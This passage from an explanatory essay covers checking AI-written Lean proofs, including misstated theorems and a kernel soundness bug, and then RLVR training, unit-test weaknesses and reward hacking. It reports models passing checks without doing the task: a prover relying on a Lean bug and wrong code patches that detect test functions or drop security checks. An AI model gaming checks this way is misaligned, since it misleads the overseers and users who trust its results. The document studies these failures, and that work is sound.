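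The kernel catches mistakes like sign errors, so we would expect this pattern if formal checking works. But three cases are weak evidence. If the errors had fallen on manuscripts at random, all three affected manuscripts would have lacked Lean code about one time in six. The manuscripts may also have shared a single mistake, which would make the evidence even weaker. The way the kernel works is a better reason to trust the checked manuscripts.

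In November, Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how mathematicians and programmers rushed to run the proof through additional checkers. They wanted to know whether the formal statement expressed the hypothesis and whether the checkers had worked.

### When the theorem is not the one people meant

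Buzzard gives an example of a false statement that looks right: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This resembles Fermat's Last Theorem, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the sentence as a meaningful statement even though it is false, but the kernel would not accept any proof of it.

A misstatement of this sort wastes effort but doesn't produce a false success. An error that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous, because someone can prove the easier version and believe they have proved the original.

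Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for both kinds in five collections of Lean problems that developers use to test AI provers. They found several ways for a statement to go wrong:

- **A missing condition.** One textbook exercise applies to finite-dimensional spaces, but its Lean version left out "finite-dimensional".
- **A missing part.** A problem asked for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which the two sides are equal, but the Lean version contained only the inequality.
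- **An impossible assumption.** One statement assumed that a sequence had no repeating period shorter than N. The Lean version counted zero as a period, and every sequence trivially "repeats" after zero steps. Nothing satisfied the assumption, so any conclusion followed from it.
- **An unexpected convention.** In Lean, 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers, and any number divided by zero is 0. A formula that relies on ordinary subtraction or division can change its meaning without causing an error.

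Their automatic tools produced 4,833 findings across 13 versions of the collections, which contain about 10,000 problems in total. Many findings were only warnings, such as a division whose divisor might be zero, and the total counts a problem more than once if it appears in several versions, so these figures do not show that nearly half the problems were wrong. The tools mechanically proved a fault for 398 findings, more than half of them in the ProverBench collection.

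Such faults can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove. Two AI provers had solved none of the original versions, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. In another collection, repairing statements that were too weak lowered the provers' success rates. The two effects can partly cancel, so an overall score may look reasonable even when many of the individual results mean little.

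A weak statement can also produce what looks like a discovery. An AI system called Aristotle proved the Lean version of one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems, but that version was easier than the question Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake until the system found a trivial proof, which looks suspicious for a famous problem. A misstatement that still required a long proof would attract less suspicion.

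Some published Lean code is not meant to prove the main result. Buzzard estimates that this is true of about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's October release. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary that falls short of the full conjecture. OpenAI never said that the code proved the full conjecture, but a reader who knew only that the manuscript came with Lean code could easily assume that it did.

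One answer is for people to check the statement and leave the proof to Lean. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, argues that this lets people supervise work that is too long or too difficult for anyone to read. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes up hundreds of pages, but the theorem fits in a sentence. A person has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the ordinary one, because a program can't do that. Miranda adds that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof.

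The approach works well when the statement is short and uses definitions that experts have already examined, such as those in Mathlib. Newer mathematics often lacks such definitions. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and as of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

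Buzzard considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that these definitions are right. If one of the groups on the list were defined wrongly, the classification would probably be false and so impossible to prove. That argument is persuasive for a theorem that leaves little room for error, but less so when a mistake in the definitions could make the theorem easier to prove.

AI systems can help find misstatements, but people still have to make the final decision. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked a language model to look for errors in 92 problems with known faults. It found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Fully automatic translation is even riskier. *Checking the Checkers* describes a system that translates a model's answers into Lean and then tries to prove them. Only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right, even though its last step was a formal proof.

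Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports how the owners of a small website tested their own claims with Buzzard's four questions: does the Lean statement match the text, does the code run, does it use only the stated axioms, and does a second kernel agree? The proofs in this small sample were sound, and six kernels accepted all 26 files. But 13 of the website's descriptions overstated what the files proved, and two files no longer worked with the latest version of Lean.

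### When the kernel has a bug

A correct statement is not enough if the kernel accepts an invalid proof. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, made with the help of AI, that deliberately exploited a bug in the kernel. Lean accepted it, and so did a recent version of nanoda, a separate checker that another programmer had written in a different language.

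de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. By placing invalid material there, someone could make it accept a contradiction, and every statement follows from a contradiction. nanoda did examine that part, but the version Kumar used had an unrelated bug. Its developers had already fixed that bug, about a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. The false proof was built to pass through both gaps. Three days after Kumar published it, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short example and reported the bug, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

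People use more than one proof checker because two separately written programs are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same proof by accident. But an attacker who knows a bug in each program can construct a proof that exploits both, much as the program that beat KataGo steered games toward positions KataGo misjudged.

Paulson (2026), who created the proof assistant Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that proof objects are unnecessary. A programming language can protect a small set of inference rules so that no other part of the program can create a theorem, and then nothing needs to be stored for a second check. Paulson compared keeping proof objects to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either, and knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed.

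Evidence against that view appeared two days later. OpenAI had helped Lean's developers look for further kernel bugs with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity. According to de Moura, it found several, and nanoda caught all of them. Because these bugs came from a deliberate search and were not false theorems that people had believed, they show what a second checker can do but not how often it will matter. De Moura also argues that proof objects allow a checker to run separately from the program that built the proof, which may contain malicious code.

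Comparator was designed for that situation. The person who wants a theorem writes its statement in a trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can affect, and checks that it proves the trusted statement using only permitted axioms. This prevents an author from quietly changing the statement or adding an axiom that assumes the answer. Comparator cannot correct a wrong statement in the trusted file, and it still depends on a kernel. Release notes from Lean (2026) acknowledged that the July bug worked even with Comparator. The notes for the next main version, also from Lean (2026), list fixes for five confirmed bugs that could let a false proof through. Two of them affected Comparator users who did not also run an outside checker.

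A more lasting remedy is to prove that the checker itself is correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced four additional kernels that come with Lean and a command that runs them all on the same proof. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that it can never accept a contradiction, provided that standard set theory contains none. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof, closely supervised by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. People turned to con-leche when the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared.

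Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a bug in that kernel could undermine the guarantee. But the kernel bugs that de Moura described could be reached only through code that bypassed Lean's normal route for definitions, so they could affect this proof only if it contained such code. Errors could also enter when a compiler turns con-leche into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language and proved that the translation follows the same checking procedure. The two versions rely on different compilers, which are unlikely to share a bug.

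These checks take little computing power for ordinary mathematics. con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. The enormous proofs that AI systems write require much more. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory processing it. Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Another project has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura says that the current way of running outside kernels does not work at that size. Checking such proofs still takes far less work than finding them, but the people who most need an independent check may be unable to run one on their own computers.

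### A bet on whether a false proof will fool experts

In September 2026, two specialists in formal methods made a $256 bet. One wins if, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, and experienced Lean programmers who discuss it need at least 48 hours to discover the flaw. The flaw may be a subtly wrong statement or an exploited bug.

The specialist who expects this points out that AI companies have strong reasons to train models on Lean proofs. Models trained this way often find ways to pass a check without doing the task. A flaw would also be easier to hide in millions of lines of code.

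The other specialist also expects bugs and cheating, but thinks experts will notice quickly. Tricks that fool a kernel tend to fail when someone checks the same proof in another way. For example, anyone who wrote out the invalid definition in the Collatz proof as ordinary Lean code would get an error before it reached the kernel. Bypassing Lean's normal checks also requires unusual commands that a programmer can search for. This argument is strongest for kernel bugs and much weaker for misstated theorems, which may use only ordinary commands. The examples so far suggest that a wrong or incomplete statement is more likely than a kernel bug to mislead an expert.

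Whether AI systems already exploit Lean's faults is a matter of interpretation. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug, since fixed, that let a command report success although the kernel had never checked the theorem in the usual way. At least three published proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug, which Ammanamanchi and colleagues take as a sign that models trained on a checker's verdicts will find its loopholes. Breitner wrote in December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean bugs unless explicitly asked to. The two accounts are compatible, because a model can learn to use a command that happens to work without searching for bugs.

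The set theorist Asaf Karagila refuses to read any Lean code written by AI. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that the Partition Principle does not imply the axiom of choice, a question Karagila had worked on for years. Karagila (2026) writes in *Blog posts from 2026* that some people dismissed criticism of the announcement because the critic would not read the accompanying Lean proof.

Once a kernel has accepted a proof, distrust of the author is a poor reason to doubt it, because the check doesn't depend on the author's reliability. But distrust is a good reason to examine the statement and definitions if the system that wrote the proof also wrote them. Karagila's critics were therefore asking for the wrong thing if they wanted someone to read the proof line by line. To find out whether the theorem is true, a person needs to read its statement and definitions and have a reliable checker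 verify the proof.

### Correct proofs that teach nobody

A proof can pass all these tests without teaching mathematicians anything new. Dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to produce Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, proving 30,300 intermediate theorems and using 29,500 of them. Buzzard, who has led a project to formalize the theorem since 2024, says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Mathematicians had already accepted Andrew Wiles's proof from the 1990s, so the formal version added certainty to a result that was already in little doubt.

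A valid proof of a new theorem, by contrast, at least establishes that the theorem is true, but people usually want to know why. A reader of Computational Complexity contrasted the Navier–Stokes result with Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which introduced techniques that mathematicians later used elsewhere. Lance Fortnow notes in the post itself that researchers now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written an explanation that others can follow. Buckmaster held back one result because its Lean check had not finished.

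Some of the difficulty comes from the writing. According to a comment that theHigherGeometer (2026) shared on Mastodon, most of OpenAI's October papers were hard to read, even for experts, but Fortnow asked Claude for a clearer version of one and got it. A proof that is hard to read may therefore become understandable later, if somebody thinks it worth the effort. Karagila reported in November that most of the mathematicians he had talked to were in no hurry to read the papers, and that some were debating whether anyone needed to.

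Lean lets people apply a theorem without reading or understanding its proof, because it checks that they have met the theorem's conditions. Formal proofs are also easier to revise. Freer and Subramanian cite an example from the mathematician Terence Tao, in which someone improves a constant in a result from 12 to 11, changes the number in the Lean code, and sees exactly which later steps need attention.

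That usefulness depends on the quality of the shared definitions. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalization but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. If one project adopts another's definitions without anyone reading them, a mistake in a definition changes the meaning of every theorem that uses it, and the kernel will still accept correct proofs of them.

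## Answer keys and unit tests in training language models

Lean checks every step of a proof, but developers train most language models against simpler checks. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the model's final answer with an answer key. For a programming problem, it runs the model's code on *unit tests*, which are sample inputs paired with the correct outputs. *Checking the Checkers* traces the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to Tülu 3, a training recipe that the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024.

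### How RLVR works

The best-known example comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe training with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question. DeepSeek used 16.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
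3. A program compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. Training raises the probability of the answers that beat the average and lowers the probability of the others.

The comparison in step 3 uses this formula:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward of answer i, mean(r) is the group's average reward, and std(r) is the standard deviation of the rewards, which measures how much they vary. A_i estimates the advantage in Kakade and Langford's lemma, which is how much better answer i did than the model's usual attempt.

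Suppose a model writes four answers and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.58. The table gives the results for every possible group of four.

| Right answers out of four | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
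|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | none to penalize |

Training reinforces a success most strongly when it is rare in its group, which suits a learner looking for good departures from human demonstrations. But the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 attempts will include a success about 15% of the time. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, that falls to about 0.16%.

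The advantage applies to the whole answer, so training makes a bad step in a right answer more likely along with the good ones, just as AlphaGo's training reinforced the blunders in games it won.

GRPO also limits how far one update can go. It multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one, and it *clips* this ratio. With a limit of 0.2, the training objective stops improving once a right answer is more than 1.2 times as likely as before, or a wrong answer less than 0.8 times as likely. A separate penalty grows as the model moves away from a reference copy. The Diplomacy agents used a policy that imitated people as the reference throughout training. DeepSeek instead replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed changes to the model without tying it to human text.

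### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

To test whether human ways of reasoning were limiting models, DeepSeek skipped the usual step of training a model to imitate worked answers before reinforcement learning. It started with a *base model*, which is trained only to predict text, in this case 14.8 trillion words and word fragments from web pages and books. It then applied the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

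During training, the model's score on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this during reinforcement learning. Training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, so the program checked about 5.3 million answers. Human graders would have cost more than $260 million at $50 per review, the price in the earlier search example.

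AlphaGo Zero started from random moves, but R1-Zero, whose name recalls it, started from a model already trained on a great deal of human mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues also note that some of the web pages in the training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero therefore shows that a model can do without worked solutions at the second stage of training, but not that it could do without human examples.

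R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore built a second model, DeepSeek-R1, from the same base. DeepSeek first trained it on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a readable, conversational style, then used further rounds of reinforcement learning and imitation. One reward encouraged the model to stay in a single language. This slightly lowered its performance, but DeepSeek kept the reward because people found the answers easier to read.

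| Test | R1-Zero | After the readable examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese high school olympiad 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 71.5% |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 83.3% |
| Competitive programming rating (Codeforces) | 1444 | 1534 | 2029 |

The model that had imitated the readable examples scored about 19 points lower than R1-Zero on AIME, but later training more than made up the difference. The final model still scored lower than R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad and the science questions. On these figures, the worked examples helped the model's communication more than its mathematics. That can still be worthwhile, because a person judging an unusual solution needs to be able to follow it.

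### Whether training goes beyond the base model

A jump from 15.6% to 77.9% could mean that the model learned to solve problems it could not solve before, or that it became more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish these explanations by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right.

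The researchers compared models from before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Most were small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The RLVR models did better when given one attempt, but the original models caught up as the number of attempts grew, and usually overtook them. In one experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO and tested it on 821 competition problems it had not seen.

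| Training steps | Right on one attempt | Right at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without adding new ones.

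With enough attempts, a model can also reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have about a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On one set of simpler problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems they checked, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems and the trained model for 4 of 6. Luck therefore doesn't explain most of the base model's successes, though the AIME samples are tiny.

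The evidence that RLVR adds little is stronger than the evidence that it removes solutions the model could already find. The researchers tried six versions of the training algorithm. On the 821 competition problems, three of the trained models slightly beat the base model at 256 attempts, solving 69.2% to 69.7% of the problems against 69.1%. On an easier set, all six beat it by about one percentage point or less. The clear losses came mainly from continuing to train after single-attempt scores had nearly stopped improving.

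Even if Yue and colleagues are right, the gain is useful, because a user with a new problem often has no checker to pick out the one right answer in 256. Training on checked answers makes some of those rare solutions common enough to use without a check. The rare answer may already be one the human demonstrators would hardly ever have written, much as AlphaGo's imitation network gave move 37 a tiny probability before the search picked it out.

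Yue and colleagues attribute the difference from AlphaGo Zero to the number of possible actions. Language allows so many answers that random attempts almost never succeed, so a language model has to start with human text. Most attempts that stray far from that text are nonsense, and the checker rejects them. In the same study, practice against an answer key did not extend what the model could do, but training it to imitate the written reasoning of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 did, and it solved far more problems at every number of attempts.

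### Replies to Yue and colleagues

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that the measure hides real gains. If a problem's chance of success on each attempt is p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model solves a problem with probability p = 1/8 per attempt, its pass@256 is already practically 1. Further training on that problem can't meaningfully raise pass@256, but it can narrow the range of answers the model gives and so hurt its chances on other problems. In a standard run, most updates go to problems like this.

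Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell. In another experiment, the model trained only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong. GRPO gives no signal in that case, so the training had to penalize wrong answers directly. This raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult tests.

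This is good evidence that a model whose total falls may still have learned something new. It is weaker evidence that any particular problem was beyond the base model. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has about a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so a problem that looks newly solvable may only have become somewhat easier.

*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) describes a clearer case, in which a model that reads images was trained to find its way through mazes. The base model could handle only very short routes and never solved mazes with routes of at least five steps and two turns, even with 512 attempts. After training, the model solved about 10% of mazes with two turns. A model with even a 1% chance of solving a maze on each attempt would fail 512 times in a row less than 1% of the time. Here RLVR produced a large change in ability, but the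 base model was poor at the task and the short routes gave it early successes to build on.

The results also depend on how long training lasts. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes an early phase that concentrates on known solutions and can narrow the range of problems a model solves, followed by a phase that explores and can widen that range. Because each round samples answers from the current model, many small changes can in principle take the model far from its starting point, as long as some answers succeed along the way. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) concludes that the usual recipe mostly preserves the range of problems the base model can solve, and questions whether RLVR alone could teach advanced reasoning to a model as weak as GPT-2 (2019).

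### Rewards assigned at random

One experiment raised the possibility that part of the gain doesn't come from the checker. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had nothing to do with whether its answers were right. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the model's score on MATH-500, a common test of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points.

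A random reward accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, so by the odds rule its acceptance is no evidence that an answer is right. The improvement must come from something the model already had. It was also largely specific to Qwen models, while models from two other families improved little or got worse.

There are three explanations, and researchers have not settled which is right:

- **Clipping.** Shao and colleagues suggest that random pushes up and down do not cancel exactly when GRPO clips them. The imbalance favors a habit the model already had, of reasoning in the style of computer code, which happens to help it with mathematics.
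- **Memorized test problems.** In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu and colleagues gave the model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while a Llama model of similar size managed 3.8%. On a test that the models could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains.
- **A strong starting model.** *Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2026) argues that the clipping effect is too small to explain the gains, and finds them in some models outside the Qwen family.

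On AIME 2025, a newer test, the gains from random rewards largely vanished, which fits the memorization account best. Memorization would also affect the dispute about pass@k. If a base model has seen a test's solutions, it will solve more problems in 256 attempts than it could by reasoning alone, which makes it harder for the trained model to solve any that the base model can't. Yue and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both used Qwen models, but Yue and colleagues also reported programming and image results, which don't depend on the same mathematics tests.

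To find out whether the model learned from their checker's rewards, developers can repeat the training with random rewards and subtract the resulting gain from the original one. They also need test problems that are newer than the model.

### Long tasks

The systems of 2026 are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can take models beyond what people have written. Models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and finished the Navier–Stokes proof, and no human text contained those results. Anthropic also says the payments company Stripe reported that, in early testing, Claude Fable 5 took a day to make a change across 50 million lines of code that would have taken a team more than two months by hand.

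These results don't directly refute Yue and colleagues, because a fair test would give the base models the same tasks and the same amount of computation. But on a long task, a gain in reliability can amount to a new ability. Suppose a proof needs 5,000 steps, and a model that makes a mistake can't recover. If each step is right 99% of the time, the proof succeeds less than once in 10²¹ attempts. If each step is right 99.9% of the time, it succeeds about once in 150 attempts, which is feasible for a search with a good checker. A model might be able to take each step before reinforcement learning and still have no realistic chance of producing the proof.

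Yue and colleagues tested single answers to fairly short problems, where a base model can make up for low reliability with 256 attempts, but it cannot do this in a long task.

### What a matching answer shows

An answer key checks only the final answer, not the reasoning. Yue and colleagues present a base model's solution to one of the hardest AIME 2024 problems as an example of correct reasoning. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four items on a list. After several failed starts, the model sets up the right equation, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. Because the model subtracts one sum from the other, the two errors of 100 cancel and it reaches the correct answer, 73.

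Grading against an answer key would give this solution the same reward as a flawless one, and GRPO would make the faulty sums a little more likely along with the rest of the solution. The researchers selected the example by hand, which suggests that people can easily miss such errors too. The errors matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to trust the model on a problem without a key, though they do no harm to someone who only needs the answer to this one.

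Answer keys can also lead to correct answers being rejected, for example when a program that compares text treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a study called *TinyV* examined 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct, mostly with differences in language, formatting or notation. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers on exactly equivalent rewrites of the reference answer, and the configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. These errors most affect a learner that expresses correct answers in unusual ways, so they discourage some of the departures that training is supposed to find.

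### What passing the tests shows

Unit tests check a program only on the inputs they contain, and there are often few tests. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on small Python problems with three tests each.

In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), Liu, Xia and colleagues expanded the tests 80-fold for HumanEval, a widely used set of short Python problems. The largest drop in pass rates was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on the measure. They also found errors in 11% of the original reference solutions. But adding tests doesn't always make the results more accurate. In a similar comparison on the problems that Plesner and colleagues used, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found that the original tests accepted 15.3% of samples that an extended set rejected. On inspection, only about half of these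 samples were wrong.

Tests for larger programs leave more room for error. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a fault and must write a *patch*, a change to the code that fixes it. The tests come from the project developers' own fix.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a language model try to write wrong patches that would pass the tests. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the model succeeded on 28.5% of the sampled tasks, but Rajan's November version of the study gives 22.4%. The model produced passing patches for 14 of 49 tasks (28.6%), but on three of those tasks the only passing patches were the correct fix or a trivial rewording of it, which leaves 11. A stronger model succeeded on 57.8% of tasks.

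Some of the wrong patches were blatant. One applied the faulty old behavior only when it detected that particular test functions were running, and another handled only the exact file names in the test. Others differed from the real fix in ways that may not matter. Counting only patches that behave differently on a case the problem description mentions lowers the rates to 8.2% for the weaker attacker and 21.8% for the stronger one.

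These figures measure how easily the tests can be fooled, not how often models fool them in ordinary use. The attacker had permission to cheat and saw the tests and part of the real fix, and the 49 tasks came from only two projects. Rajan therefore also examined 873 test-passing patches that an AI coding agent had written and developers had used to train another model. About 19.4% behaved differently from the reference fix on a case in the problem description. Reviews by language models labeled between 6.4% and 10.5% of the 873 as wrong, including one that dropped the security checks from a login service. No person checked the labels, so the true rate could differ, but even the lowest estimate means that about one in 16 of these training examples contained a wrong fix.

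Better tests are possible but hard to write automatically. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block the wrong patches, 61.9% of those tests also rejected the reference fix. Existing tests also vary widely in strength. Simple attacks succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks in one newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro V2, and on 9 of 112 in another, DeepSWE.

### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

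In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because some of its tasks were faulty. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

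Most of the faults caused tests to reject correct solutions. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one test required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not request. In one of these tasks, the original developers had fixed three bugs at once and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one. Rajan found the opposite error, wrong patches that pass the tests, so a single benchmark can be both too strict and too lax.

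The other reason was that models had seen the solutions. Given a few words from a task's description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix the developers had written. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce a fix or details of the description for some tasks. A model that knows the hidden name `get_annotation` can pass a test that a capable programmer without that knowledge would fail. In that case the test rewards agreement with the human demonstrator, although a checker is meant to accept correct solutions that differ from the demonstration.

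OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. When it later audited that one, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

### Whether a maintainer would merge the change

Software developers need code that is correct, but they also have to read it, maintain it and fit it into the rest of a project. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark from the company Cognition that measures whether a project's *maintainer*, the person who decides what goes into the code, would merge a change. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines tests hidden from the model with criteria that maintainers wrote. These cover correct behavior, damage to existing features, clean style and the project's own conventions.

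Cognition's researchers argue that existing benchmarks have shown that models can write correct code, so the question now is whether they can write good code. The company released version 2.0 of FrontierCode in October 2026.

FrontierCode gives better evidence of useful code than a test suite alone, but weaker justification for departing from human demonstrations, because its criteria are maintainers' judgments about how to write software in their projects. A change that solves the problem in a way the maintainers would never have chosen might lose points for that, even if the new way is better. Judging whether an unusual design is sound requires results that the maintainers' habits don't influence, such as measurements of speed and failures in use.

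### Programs short enough to check completely

AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system, produced code that allowed such a check. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz et al., *Nature*, 2023) describes how the system treated programming as a game. Each move added one low-level processor instruction, and the reward depended on whether the program sorted correctly and how fast it ran. AlphaDev used the same kind of search as AlphaZero and did not start from human programs.

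AlphaDev's program for sorting three numbers had 17 instructions, one fewer than the best version people had written. Call the numbers A, B and C. An earlier step ensures that B is no larger than C, so the smallest of the three must be the smaller of A and B. The standard program still compares all three, while AlphaDev's compares only A and B. Read on its own, the shorter step looks like a mistake because it seems to ignore C.

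Testing can fully verify the shortcut. These programs only compare and copy numbers, so what they do depends on the order of the inputs, not their exact values. Three numbers can have 13 possible orders, counting ties, and a program that sorts one example of each will sort any list of three numbers. For five numbers, 541 tests are enough, even though five 32-bit numbers have about 10⁴⁸ possible combinations of values. No number of tests could fully verify an ordinary patch to a large project.

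Speed can't be checked completely in this way because it depends on the processor and the data, so engineers have to measure it on the machines they care about. The maintainers of LLVM, a widely used set of programming tools, accepted the new routines into their C++ sorting library.

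## What training does with a checker's mistakes

A wrong sorting program cannot pass a test on every possible order of its inputs. Most checkers are less thorough, so developers estimate a checker's error rate by running it on a sample of answers. If the sample comes from the model before training starts, the estimate can be badly wrong by the end of training, because training makes the answers the checker accepts more common, including wrong ones.

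### Acceptance can rise while correctness falls

Let p be the share of a model's answers that the checker accepts, and let q be the share of those accepted answers that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a right answer, then

share of all answers that are right = p(1 − q)

Training raises p because p is the average reward. The reward doesn't depend on q. Suppose p rises from 50% to 80% during training while q rises from 10% to 50%.

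| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers, p | 50% | 80% |
| Wrong share of accepted answers, q | 10% | 50% |
| Right answers, p(1 − q) | 45% | 40% |
| Accepted wrong answers, pq | 5% | 40% |
| False-positive rate | about 9% | about 67% |

The developers see the reward climb by 30 points, but the model has become worse at the task. This is *reward hacking*, which means raising the checker's score without doing the intended task. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, rises from 5/55 before training to 40/60 after. By the odds rule, the checker's acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 11 before training, but by only 1.5 after.

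An early evaluation could miss the problem. If p and q both rise at a steady rate, the share of right answers grows from 45% to a peak of about 46% a little under a third of the way through, then falls.

### When the wrong share grows

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived the conditions for this. They treat training as a smooth process that always changes the model in the direction that raises the reward fastest. Writing ṗ and q̇ for the rates at which p and q change, they show that the reward rises while correctness falls exactly when, at some moment,

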